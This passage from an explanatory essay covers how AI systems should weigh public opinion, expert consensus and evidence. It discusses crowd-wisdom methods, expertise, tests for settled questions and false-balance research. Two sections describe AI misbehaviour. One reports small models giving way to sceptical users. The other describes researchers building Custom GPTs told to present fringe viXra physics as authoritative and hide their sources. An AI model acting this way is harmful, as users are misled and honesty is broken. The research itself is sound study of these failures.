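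The argument for the method involves two possible worlds. In the one where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people would say yes, and in the one where it isn't, 60% would. Respondents know both figures but not which world they live in, so on average they predict something between 60% and 90%. If the actual vote is 60%, it is below the average prediction, which points to the world where the answer is no.

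Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the two sides were roughly equally confident about Philadelphia. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always identify the correct answer. They construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers.

The researchers tested the method on 490 items, including US state capitals, general knowledge, market prices of artworks, and images of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most people predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, which gave the method little information to use. On the 290 items for which the researchers had measured confidence, the method made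 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

The artworks show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters. An average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote was right only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person.

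The method can't make up for evidence that nobody in the group has, and people could manipulate it by giving dishonest predictions. It may also fail when respondents misjudge how common a fringe belief is. If they predict that 2% of the public thinks the Moon landings were faked and the real figure is 6%, the method selects the conspiracy theory. The method assumes that people know how the vote would go in each possible world, but they can easily get this wrong on political topics. Ordinary opinion polls rarely ask respondents to predict other people's answers, so an AI developer couldn't apply the method to most existing survey data.

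### How can a layperson recognise an expert?

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skills to answer new questions about it, which means that knowing slightly more than a badly misinformed public is not enough. A layperson can't check those beliefs directly, so Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help them choose between two rival experts: the arguments the rivals give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. Journalists face the same problem when they choose whom to quote, and a paper from the Reuters Institute (2026) offers similar rules of thumb.

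Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople can't use this evidence well in the disputes where they most need it. Goldman suggests, for example, that an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who can't, even if the listener can't follow the details. He admits that polished speakers can fake this. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

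Agreement among experts is more useful, but how much more depends on how independent the experts are, as the guru example shows. Climate change deniers accept that most scientists disagree with them, but attribute that consensus to groupthink. Scientists do rely on each other constantly, and Levy points out that only someone who knows a field well can tell when they rely on each other too much.

Credentials have a similar problem. Frederick Seitz, who helped cast doubt on mainstream science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Long-running disputes tend to have highly qualified people on both sides, partly because those who want to create doubt seek them out.

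Evidence about experts' interests can be concrete. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Levy replies that climate scientists also need grants and want prestige, and that a layperson who is seriously unsure whom to trust can't tell which pressures distort the results more. Levy seems too pessimistic about cases like the drug studies, where somebody has measured the difference.

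Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. If someone's predictions keep coming true, even a layperson can infer that the person has special knowledge. Levy objects that in lasting disputes, the two sides also disagree about what happened. Economists and epidemiologists, for example, still argue over whether COVID-19 lockdowns did more good than harm. Where success is easy to see, people have usually already settled on whom to trust.

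Levy concludes that these criteria mostly help people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. People who start with bad sources will apply the same criteria and end up trusting bad experts. So a developer who tells a model to follow "qualified experts" hasn't settled whose qualifications it should recognise. A model can at least search many more old predictions than a layperson could and compare them with what happened, if the outcome isn't in dispute.

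### Knowing best and being in charge

Giving experts more weight may sound undemocratic. The philosopher David Estlund discusses an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets it out in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats reject one of the first two steps, but Estlund argues against the third.

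Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies this to a proposal to give economists more political power. He thinks it would be wrong to impose the economists' decisions on citizens, even if the economists are right, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they are.

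Estlund doesn't reject all authority. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". *Authority and Expertise* makes a separate argument against expert rule, close to Levy's worry. If citizens can't identify and follow the right experts more reliably than they can judge the issues themselves, the experts' orders don't give them the help that would justify obeying.

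Estlund's objection doesn't show that an AI system should give everyone's factual beliefs equal weight. When a system tells a resident that a bypass will probably cut traffic, partly because a traffic engineer thinks so, it isn't making anyone obey the engineer. The resident can still disagree and vote against the bypass. The objection does apply if the system concludes that the town should build the bypass because the engineer wants it. It would apply even more strongly if the council let the system decide.

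### Expertise from experience

People can also know things from personal experience. Someone who regularly receives abuse online may recognise a veiled insult that others miss. Goldman mentions feminist epistemologists' concern that a field that excludes certain points of view may fail to gather relevant evidence or to see why it matters. This matters in practice for AI developers, who use people's ratings to train models on which responses are toxic.

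*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings of a language model's responses depend on who gives them. Each of 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five responses that a model without safety filters had given to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Age, political orientation and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, but they did affect some other ratings. For example, Black participants rated the responses 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

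The researchers then trained separate models on women's and men's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings produced text that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity. This shows that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but not that the women were more accurate. Weighting raters by competence would require knowing which responses really were toxic, and the study had no independent way to determine that.

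A person's group is also a poor predictor of what they will say. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ratings of toxicity, it was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A developer who gave all women one weight and all men another would hide most of the disagreement.

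How the researchers handled that disagreement made more difference than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 when they kept only responses on which all raters agreed. The last method left far fewer examples to learn from, which may explain part of its poor result. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229), so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. A minority of raters who find a response toxic may have noticed something real, and a majority vote throws that information away. (Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time.)

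### Is there such a thing as moral expertise?

The lack of an answer key is an even greater problem for moral questions. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral expertise exists, because people who study ethics have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts better than most, and have time to gather the relevant facts and think them through. He thought it would be surprising if this gave them no advantage over someone who had never considered the question.

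One counterargument is that nobody can check whether moral philosophers' answers are right. Everyone in Santa Fe can see Goldman's eclipse when it happens, but no event will show everyone whether a quieter town centre was worth the loss of a meadow. A philosopher can have a record of careful arguments, but not of answers that people with different values would accept as correct. Without such a record, there is no value of $p$ to put into the formula for competence weights, and there are no seed questions for Cooke's method.

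This means that a poll of moral philosophers can't be evidence for an answer in the way a poll of climate scientists can. But it doesn't prove that all moral opinions are equally good, since a question can have a right answer that nobody can verify. Goldman also recognises a weaker kind of expert, someone who knows the evidence and arguments in a field well but may still reach the wrong conclusions. Moral philosophers are clearly experts in this sense. When a resident asks an AI system about the meadow, it can use philosophers' arguments to explain what is at stake without treating their majority view as the answer.

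## Who decides that a question is settled?

A question is settled when the evidence is strong enough that a competent answer states one conclusion. An AI system that answers settled and open questions differently needs some way to tell them apart. Teachers have the same problem, and philosophers of education have argued about it for decades. A teacher can teach a claim directively, by trying to persuade pupils that it is true or false, or non-directively, by explaining the competing views and leaving pupils to make up their own minds.

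### Three tests from the classroom

Robert Dearden compared ways of deciding which questions to teach as controversial in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), and Michael Hand developed Dearden's argument in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) describes the three tests at the centre of the debate.

Under the **behavioural test**, a question is open if a number of people disagree about it. Dearden objected that children disagree about spelling and capital cities, even though the answers are well established. He also thought the test would teach pupils to confuse what is true with what some group believes. Hand adds that people rarely argue about questions remote from their lives, even when several answers are possible, so a lack of dispute doesn't show that a question is settled.

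The **political test**, which is meant for moral questions, treats a question as open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't imply an answer. Hand's main objection is that the line between public and private values marks where the state may use force, whereas a teacher is only giving advice. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a guide to an earlier paper by Hand, gives the example that the state shouldn't dictate what people eat, but schools can reasonably encourage a good diet.

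Public values also change. Anders and Shudak point out that public morality once condemned divorce, then became divided over it, and now accepts it. Teachers who followed the political test would have taught that divorce was wrong in one generation and acceptable in another, without anyone having found a better argument.

The **epistemic test**, which Dearden proposed and Hand defends, treats a question as open only if people can hold contrary views "without those views being contrary to reason". Hand argues that education should above all make pupils more rational. If teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, he says, pupils will conclude that beliefs need consensus rather than evidence.

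Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts a version of the test but not this argument for it. He agrees with the critics Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith that a maths teacher who withholds an answer doesn't lead pupils to think there isn't one. He argues from harm instead, saying that if only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer and they told nobody, they would be doing something wrong. He therefore defends the epistemic test for "momentous" claims, meaning those that people would be seriously worse off for getting wrong.

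### Flat Earth, abortion and COVID-19

The three tests give different results for the shape of the Earth, the ethics of abortion and the origin of COVID-19.

| Question | Behavioural test | Political test | Epistemic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | Open, if a few dissenters are enough | Public values imply no answer | Settled |
| Is abortion morally wrong? | Open | Depends on how one reads public values | Open |
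| Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory? | Open | Public values imply no answer | Open, but not necessarily evenly balanced |

Some people believe that the Earth is flat, so its shape is an open question under the behavioural test unless someone sets a minimum number of dissenters. But any minimum would be arbitrary, and a flat-Earth campaign could recruit enough people to reach it. The political test doesn't help, because a commitment to liberty and equality has no bearing on the Earth's shape. Only the epistemic test classifies the question as settled for the right reason.

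The political test's answer on abortion depends on which public value someone puts first. One person might say women's liberty settles the matter, and another might say the right to life does. Law doesn't provide a stable answer either. The US Constitution protected abortion when Anders and Shudak wrote in 2016, but the Supreme Court withdrew that protection in 2022. Anders and Shudak consider the question open under the epistemic test, and cite the reasoning in court decisions as evidence that people on both sides have thought it through. But court decisions are about what the law may forbid, so moral philosophers' arguments are probably better evidence.

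The epistemic test can also settle a moral question. In the paper that Aldridge's guide covers, Hand examines three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, finds none of them rationally defensible, and concludes that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Aldridge suggests that a critic could look for a defensible argument that Hand missed. Applying the test still requires someone to judge which arguments are defensible.

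The origin of COVID-19 is a factual question, but it is still open. By 2023, many virologists thought that the virus had passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, but nobody had found an infected animal from the start of the outbreak. US intelligence agencies were divided, and some favoured a laboratory accident. A system could call the question open and still give one explanation a credence of 80%.

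Most teachers can't assess the evidence on viruses or climate themselves, so Tillson wants them to rely on consensus among experts. He admits that individuals can know something before the experts agree. Darwin, for instance, was right about natural selection while biologists were still divided, but a schoolteacher at the time would have had trouble knowing that. Anders and Shudak likewise add a test under which an issue is open if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* similarly argues that teachers shouldn't stay neutral on evolution or global warming, which divide the public much more than the experts.

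Some liberal philosophers would limit this reliance on evidence by applying the epistemic test only within the range of what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this limit either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. At the least, the limit would make the answer to a factual question depend partly on who counts as a reasonable citizen.

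### Counting sources instead of people

Wikipedia's editors make these decisions every day, mostly by looking at published sources. Under Wikipedia's due-weight rule, an article should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The rule explicitly excludes how common a view is among the general public or among Wikipedia's own editors.

The due-weight rule still allots space within an answer in proportion to support, but support is measured among publications instead of people. In the 2026 poll described earlier, 39% of US adults chose recent divine creation. An article on human evolution that matched the public would give that view more than a third of its space. Under the due-weight rule, the view gets almost none, because hardly any reliable source on biology supports it.

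In 2003, Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, suggested a rough way to apply the idea. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. Wales said a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view, even if an editor can prove it's true.

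Wikipedia follows reliable sources because the volunteers who write it can't check new proofs. As a result, it repeats an error until its sources correct it. Editors decide through public discussion which sources count as reliable.

The BBC's standard is "due impartiality", which means impartiality suited to the subject, the type of programme and the audience's likely expectations, so the two sides of a dispute don't automatically get equal time. In 2011, the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, published a review of the BBC's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. Jones thought the coverage was generally good, but found that programme makers sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. He recommended that they take more account of whether a scientific claim was really contentious, and that the BBC appoint a science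 editor, which it did.

After the review, the Trust said that journalists should distinguish opinion from fact. It warned that including an opposing view without considering how much weight it deserved could create false balance, which makes a poorly supported claim seem about as credible as a well-supported one. Journalists could still include the opposing view, as long as they told the audience how credible it was.

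The Trust was still warning about marginal opinions in a follow-up report in 2014. In August 2017, the former chancellor Nigel Lawson claimed, without challenge, on the radio programme *Today* that average global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The regulator Ofcom ruled in 2018 that the interview had broken its accuracy rules. Later that year, the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include a climate change denier to be impartial.

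### A definition that lets popularity back in

Sorensen and colleagues need a similar dividing line for Overton pluralism, since a model should present a range of answers only if no single answer is established as correct. They define an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if nearly everyone, whatever their background, would agree with it.

The word "or" creates a problem because the first half of the definition depends on evidence and the second on popularity, and the two can conflict. Gapminder asked what share of girls in low-income countries finish primary school. Only 7% of respondents picked the correct answer, 60%, which was the highest option, so the vast majority apparently believed the figure was lower. If those respondents count as people of various backgrounds, the definition makes both "60%", which researchers can verify, and "less than 60%", which nearly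 everyone agrees with, correct.

The definition of a reasonable answer has the same structure. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could find the reasonable answers by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 25%, recent divine creation would qualify in the United States, where 39% of people accept it, but not in Canada, where 20% do. A developer could avoid this by first checking whether the evidence establishes an answer, but the definitions don't give evidence priority over agreement.

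Nobody can verify that torturing someone for fun is wrong in the way that they can verify a school completion rate, yet it would be strange for a model to present this as one opinion among several. Agreement is useful here because, when it spans very different cultures and political groups, it is some indication that a moral claim doesn't just reflect one group's prejudices. A developer could count agreement only for value questions and require evidence for factual ones, but the two are often difficult to separate.

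Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a badly chosen set of reasonable answers could produce false balance. They suggest that a model could state "the support or certainty" for each answer it gives. But support and certainty are different kinds of information. A model could accurately report that 39% of Americans believe in recent divine creation while assigning that belief a probability close to zero. If it reported only the 39%, users might mistake the figure for a measure of the evidence.

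### When gatekeepers are wrong

If an AI system defers to experts or reliable sources instead of the public, some people gain the power to decide which views deserve a hearing. Those people can be wrong, and they can use the claim that a question is settled to exclude the evidence that would correct them. This is a serious objection to any rule that lets an AI system state one conclusion.

For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, the Australian researchers Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was often the cause. Many specialists were sceptical, partly because they doubted that bacteria could live in stomach acid. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes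 of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

An AI system that followed the standard textbooks of 1985 would have told almost every ulcer patient the wrong cause. Wales's rule could easily have excluded the bacterial theory at first, because so few people supported the theory. Hand's test does better, since the theory was never contrary to reason, but a gastroenterologist applying the test in 1985 might have disagreed.

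The origin of COVID-19 is a different kind of case, because the hypothesis that many people dismissed may still turn out to be false. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning suggestions that the virus didn't have a natural origin as conspiracy theories. Nobody had yet done the research needed to rule out a laboratory accident. From February 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, but it dropped the rule that May. (A natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory, so "man-made" and "leaked" are separate claims, and public debate often confused them.)

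Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that its editors made a similar mistake. He says that consensus on Wikipedia used to mean agreement on how to describe a dispute fairly. Now, he thinks, the editors who close discussions often choose a winning position, and others then cite "consensus" to stop further debate. He objects that the article on the lab-leak theory states without attribution that there is no evidence of laboratory involvement, although the FBI and the US Department of Energy dispute this. By his account, editors in 2025 also cited an earlier consensus when they refused to add newer intelligence findings to the article's introduction.

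This is one critic's account, and it doesn't show that the lab-leak theory is true. But if editors do reject new findings because of an old consensus, they are protecting that consensus from evidence that should test it. Sanger would let editors settle only how an article describes the competing positions, not which one is right.

That would work well for the origin of COVID-19 but badly for the shape of the Earth, unless editors could first decide that flat-Earthers don't have a serious case. If public disagreement were enough to make a dispute serious, Sanger's rule would become the behavioural test. Otherwise, someone would still have to judge the evidence, so there would still be gatekeepers. An AI developer has more power than any Wikipedia editor because it can make this choice for millions of users, who have no public discussion page where they can object.

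### Stating a conclusion that can change

The ulcer case shows that experts can be wrong, but it doesn't show that another method would do better. A system that presented every rejected medical theory in 1985 would have included the bacterial one, along with a great many false ones. A more practical response is to limit the damage when a consensus turns out to be wrong.

Part of the solution is to express different degrees of confidence. Tillson compares the claim that dinosaurs existed with the claim that an asteroid killed them. He thinks it would be absurd for a teacher to present both with the same confidence, since reasonable people can still doubt the second. He also wants teachers to admit that even the best-supported claims could be wrong.

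A simple calculation shows why one cut-off for "settled" won't suit every question. Suppose that a system has credence $c$ in a claim. Let $K$ be the cost of presenting the claim as settled if it is false, and $L$ the cost of presenting it as open if it is true. The expected costs are $(1-c)K$ and $cL$, so presenting the claim as settled is better when

$$c > \frac{K}{K+L}$$

If wrongly closing a question is four times as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the cut-off is 80%. If it is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 95%. For smoking and cancer, leaving people in doubt could lead to deaths, which makes $L$ large and lowers the cut-off. These harms are hard to estimate, which is one reason to give users the credence itself when a claim is near the cut-off. Someone who hears that a claim is 85% likely can apply their own cut-off.

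Giving reasons also helps. Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers say which position they find most reasonable, explain why, and ask pupils to consider how it might be wrong. In 1985, such an answer could have said that most doctors blamed acid for ulcers, that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers but many came back, and that two researchers suspected a bacterium. A patient would still have heard the mistaken consensus, but along with a reason to doubt it.

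Tillson argues that soft-directive teaching uses the same tone for everything, so pupils can't tell that the existence of dinosaurs is more settled than theories about their extinction. He also doubts that people will recognize the stronger position once they have heard the arguments. Much of the world's population still rejects the best-supported views on evolution, global warming, and vaccines and autism, he says, because few people have the training to assess the evidence. Giving reasons therefore can't replace stating a level of confidence, but an AI system can easily do both.

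The remaining safeguard is revision. The medical consensus on ulcers changed because Marshall and Warren could publish their findings and other researchers could test them. An AI system can support revision by naming the evidence that would change its answer and by telling users about credible new findings before they appear in textbooks. A developer also has to check old answers against new research, because a model trained mostly on older text may keep repeating a consensus that experts have abandoned.

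## Does false balance mislead readers, and do AI systems produce it?

Media researchers worried about false balance long before chatbots existed. In 2004, Boykoff and Boykoff argued in *Balance as Bias* that US newspapers had misrepresented the scientific consensus on climate change by giving sceptics equal coverage. More recently, in September 2025, the US president warned about taking the painkiller paracetamol in pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticises coverage that treated his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

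Critics of false balance assume it gives readers the wrong idea of what experts think. Experiments mostly support this assumption, although the effects are often small.

### Two comments beside a table of numbers

A journalist who quotes both sides could also report how many experts agree with each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether two conflicting comments still distort people's impressions of expert consensus when they are given those numbers.

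In one of the studies, 393 US residents recruited online each saw one of four statements and the percentages of a panel of leading US economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were close to a consensus on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

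The comments added no information about how many economists held each view. One question asked for the probability that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, which anyone can calculate from the percentages. For the carbon tax it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, and for the minimum wage it is about 35%.

Even so, participants who read the comments distinguished less sharply between the statements with a consensus and those without, mainly because they saw less agreement where the economists nearly all agreed. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on those issues to guide government policy. These effects were small. The effect on perceived agreement accounted for about 3% of the variation between participants that other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial η² of 0.028), and the effect on views about policy accounted for about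 2%.

Koehler also ran three studies with film reviews, with 184, 275 and 281 participants after exclusions. Participants estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were divided over the other five. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative, and one group also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. That group's estimates separated the two sets of films less clearly. The differences between the groups were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

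In the first film study, the average gap between good and mediocre films shrank only from 35.4 points to 34.3. The effect was largest in the third study, where the gap fell from 35.1 points to 30.5. Only that study made participants rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. Koehler suggests that false balance could do more harm in ordinary news, where a vivid quotation may attract more attention than a statistic. That is plausible, but the film results are weakened because Koehler excluded participants who barely distinguished good films from mediocre ones, and that distinction was the outcome the studies were measuring.

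The studies don't show why the comments had this effect. People may give a dissenter's comment too much weight even when they know the researcher sought out a dissenter. Two opposing comments may also move estimates towards the midpoint, or make everything seem uncertain.

Repetition could add to the problem, even among people who accept the science. *'Fuel to the fire'*, from the Australian National University, describes research in which more than 90% of participants accepted climate science, yet sceptics' claims still seemed truer after repetition.

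Other experiments have given mixed results. Koehler cites studies by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues, in which falsely balanced newspaper articles about vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain and more divided. But Corbett and Durfee found that adding a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. Jensen and Hurley found that a pair of conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another.

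### Can a statement about the evidence repair the damage?

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp found that reading a contrarian view made people think experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But participants showed no such drop if they then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Some of their beliefs and perceptions also moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the researchers think such statements could let journalists include fringe voices without making a settled issue look controversial.

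Two other studies had similar results. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that showing how experts divide between competing claims can reduce some of the uncertainty that readers perceive. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a 2017 experiment, a message about the scientific consensus cancelled out the effect of false-balance coverage on how much agreement people perceived. But in a preregistered online experiment on vaccination, neither a consensus message nor a rebuttal had the predicted benefits in the full sample.

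These findings can be reconciled with Koehler's. The comments misled his participants even though they had exact figures, but everyone in his studies saw those figures, including the people who read no comments. His results therefore show that conflicting comments do some harm even alongside good information, but not how much more they would do without it. The form of the information may also matter, since a plain statement that nearly all experts agree spares readers from working out what a table of numbers implies.

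Another possible remedy is to make the discussion itself proportional. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments that tested this with 887 people, mostly or entirely university students in Germany. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion with either three advocates and three opponents of vaccination, or five advocates and one opponent.

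Watching the discussion made participants less favourable to the vaccine, and the 5:1 line-up didn't reliably reduce this effect. Having an advocate answer the opponent's claims seemed to help a little in the first experiment, but not in the two larger ones. About four in five participants could recall exactly how many advocates had taken part, so they hadn't simply overlooked the imbalance.

This is evidence against the idea that the right proportions are enough to inform people. However, the experiments changed the number of speakers and kept the arguments the same. In the third, all the guests spoke, but those on each side divided up the arguments that one person had made before. An AI system that gave the better-supported view five times as many words would presumably also give it more arguments, which might inform people better.

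Warning people about false balance beforehand worked better. In the second experiment, a short explanation of the problem reduced the damage to participants' attitudes, their confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get vaccinated. In the third, it protected confidence and intention but had no significant effect on attitudes. Answering the opponent's claims had a larger effect than the warning on every measure in both experiments. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) had likewise found across six experiments that leaving a science denier unanswered harms attitudes and intentions.

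An AI system can easily combine these remedies. If a user asks about a fringe theory, it can say first that almost no experts accept the theory, then describe the theory and explain what is wrong with it. If it instead gave each side a paragraph and then listed the percentage of experts who hold each view, its answer would be closer to what misled Koehler's participants.

### Does stating the evidence cost trust?

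People who disagree with the experts might resent hearing that the evidence is against them. In the 2017 climate experiment, the consensus message increased trust in climate scientists on average but lowered it among participants who strongly supported free markets. It also lowered their trust in contrarian scientists.

So stating the evidence clearly can reduce some people's trust in scientists, including those who most need persuading. But this result covers only trust in scientists, and someone could keep trusting them while losing trust in a newspaper or chatbot that reported their views. A chatbot that gives both sides of a settled question equal weight may also please a sceptical user but lose the trust of people who know the subject.

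### How small models respond to doubt

Sycophancy might be a distinct cause of false balance in AI systems. Language models can adjust their answers to match what the user seems to want to hear. If a user says they doubt vaccines are safe, a sycophantic model might present vaccine safety as an open question.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in three models that anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some were about established facts, such as the dominant role of human activity in warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief, so that the right response was to correct it. Cheon kept each question the same and varied the attitude that the user expressed, from neutral to concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The paper reports 135,000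 responses to single prompts. (Its breakdown of three models, three topics and 22,500 conditions would give 202,500, so one of these figures appears to be wrong.)

On a scale from 0 to 3, every model scored close to the minimum for false balance and close to the maximum for fidelity to the scientific consensus, at every level of doubt. Cheon then used a finer measure, the rate of phrases that assert the consensus. On climate change, strong doubt raised this rate from 0.066 to 0.185 in Llama's answers. The rate rose by 0.054 in Qwen's answers, which also became softer in tone, and hardly changed in Mistral's.

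A change of style can alter phrase counts without any change of position, so Cheon also had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question. In 63.6% of pairs, the judge rated the answer to the strongly sceptical user as asserting the consensus more strongly.

Longer conversations were less reassuring. Cheon had the simulated user become more sceptical over five turns, ending with conspiracy theories about climate change. Llama's overall assertiveness score hardly moved (from 2.63 to 2.54), but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38, with some falling from the strongest possible assertion to the weakest, while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Perhaps an explicit myth gives the model something to refute, whereas a plain factual question leaves it more room to give way. Each condition had few questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

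The topic also mattered. Strong doubt made Llama assert the consensus more when correcting climate myths (a rise of 0.133) but less when correcting vaccine myths (a fall of 0.050). The fall is a small change in the rate of certain phrases and doesn't mean that Llama began endorsing the myths, but it is in the wrong direction on a topic where bad advice can injure people. Qwen's answers changed in nearly the same way on both topics, so not all small models have this weakness.

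To examine whether the models register a user's doubt at all, Cheon also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. At its best, the probe was right 100% of the time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it largely failed to detect the doubt. Over five turns, however, Mistral's answers became more assertive. Cheon also tried to show that these internal signals cause the behaviour, but the results were inconclusive, even in Llama.

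All three models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The most capable commercial systems are much larger and were trained differently, and Cheon leaves open whether they behave the same way. Even for small models, the results show that a developer can't test for false balance with single questions on one topic.

### Answers that say "both"

A model can also produce false balance when the user has expressed no doubt. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared a version of Llama 2 trained only to predict text with the chat version, which also had alignment training. They asked each model 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics from the ConflictingQA collection, five times each. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

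The text-prediction version mostly took one side, and its five answers to the same question often disagreed. Most of the chat version's answers fell under "both", and they were much more consistent. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism. This move offers a less worrying explanation for some of the narrowing that Sorensen and colleagues measured after alignment training. A model that always gives both sides varies less from one answer to the next, but each user may learn more from it.

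For many controversial questions, this is an improvement. The chat version's answers also scored higher for factual accuracy, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 2.30. But one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A model could usefully explain that some creationists believe there were, as long as it made clear that dinosaurs died out tens of millions of years before humans existed. Presenting the two positions as comparably credible would be false balance. The label "both" covers either kind of answer, so the study can't show how often the chat version made this mistake. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may answer such questions differently.

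### Fringe physics in a chatbot's voice

A model can also give a fringe view too much credibility by presenting it as the accepted answer, rather than as one side of a debate. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) deliberately made ChatGPT do this. They call the result "malignment", meaning alignment for a harmful purpose.

They built two Custom GPTs on the model GPT-5.1. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a user can set up with instructions and documents, without retraining the model. One specialised in gravitational waves, and the other in the fine structure constant, a number in atomic physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory can predict. Each received ten papers from viXra, an online archive of "alternative" science. Its instructions were to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream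 work, and not to give references that would lead users back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and writing the instructions took a few more.

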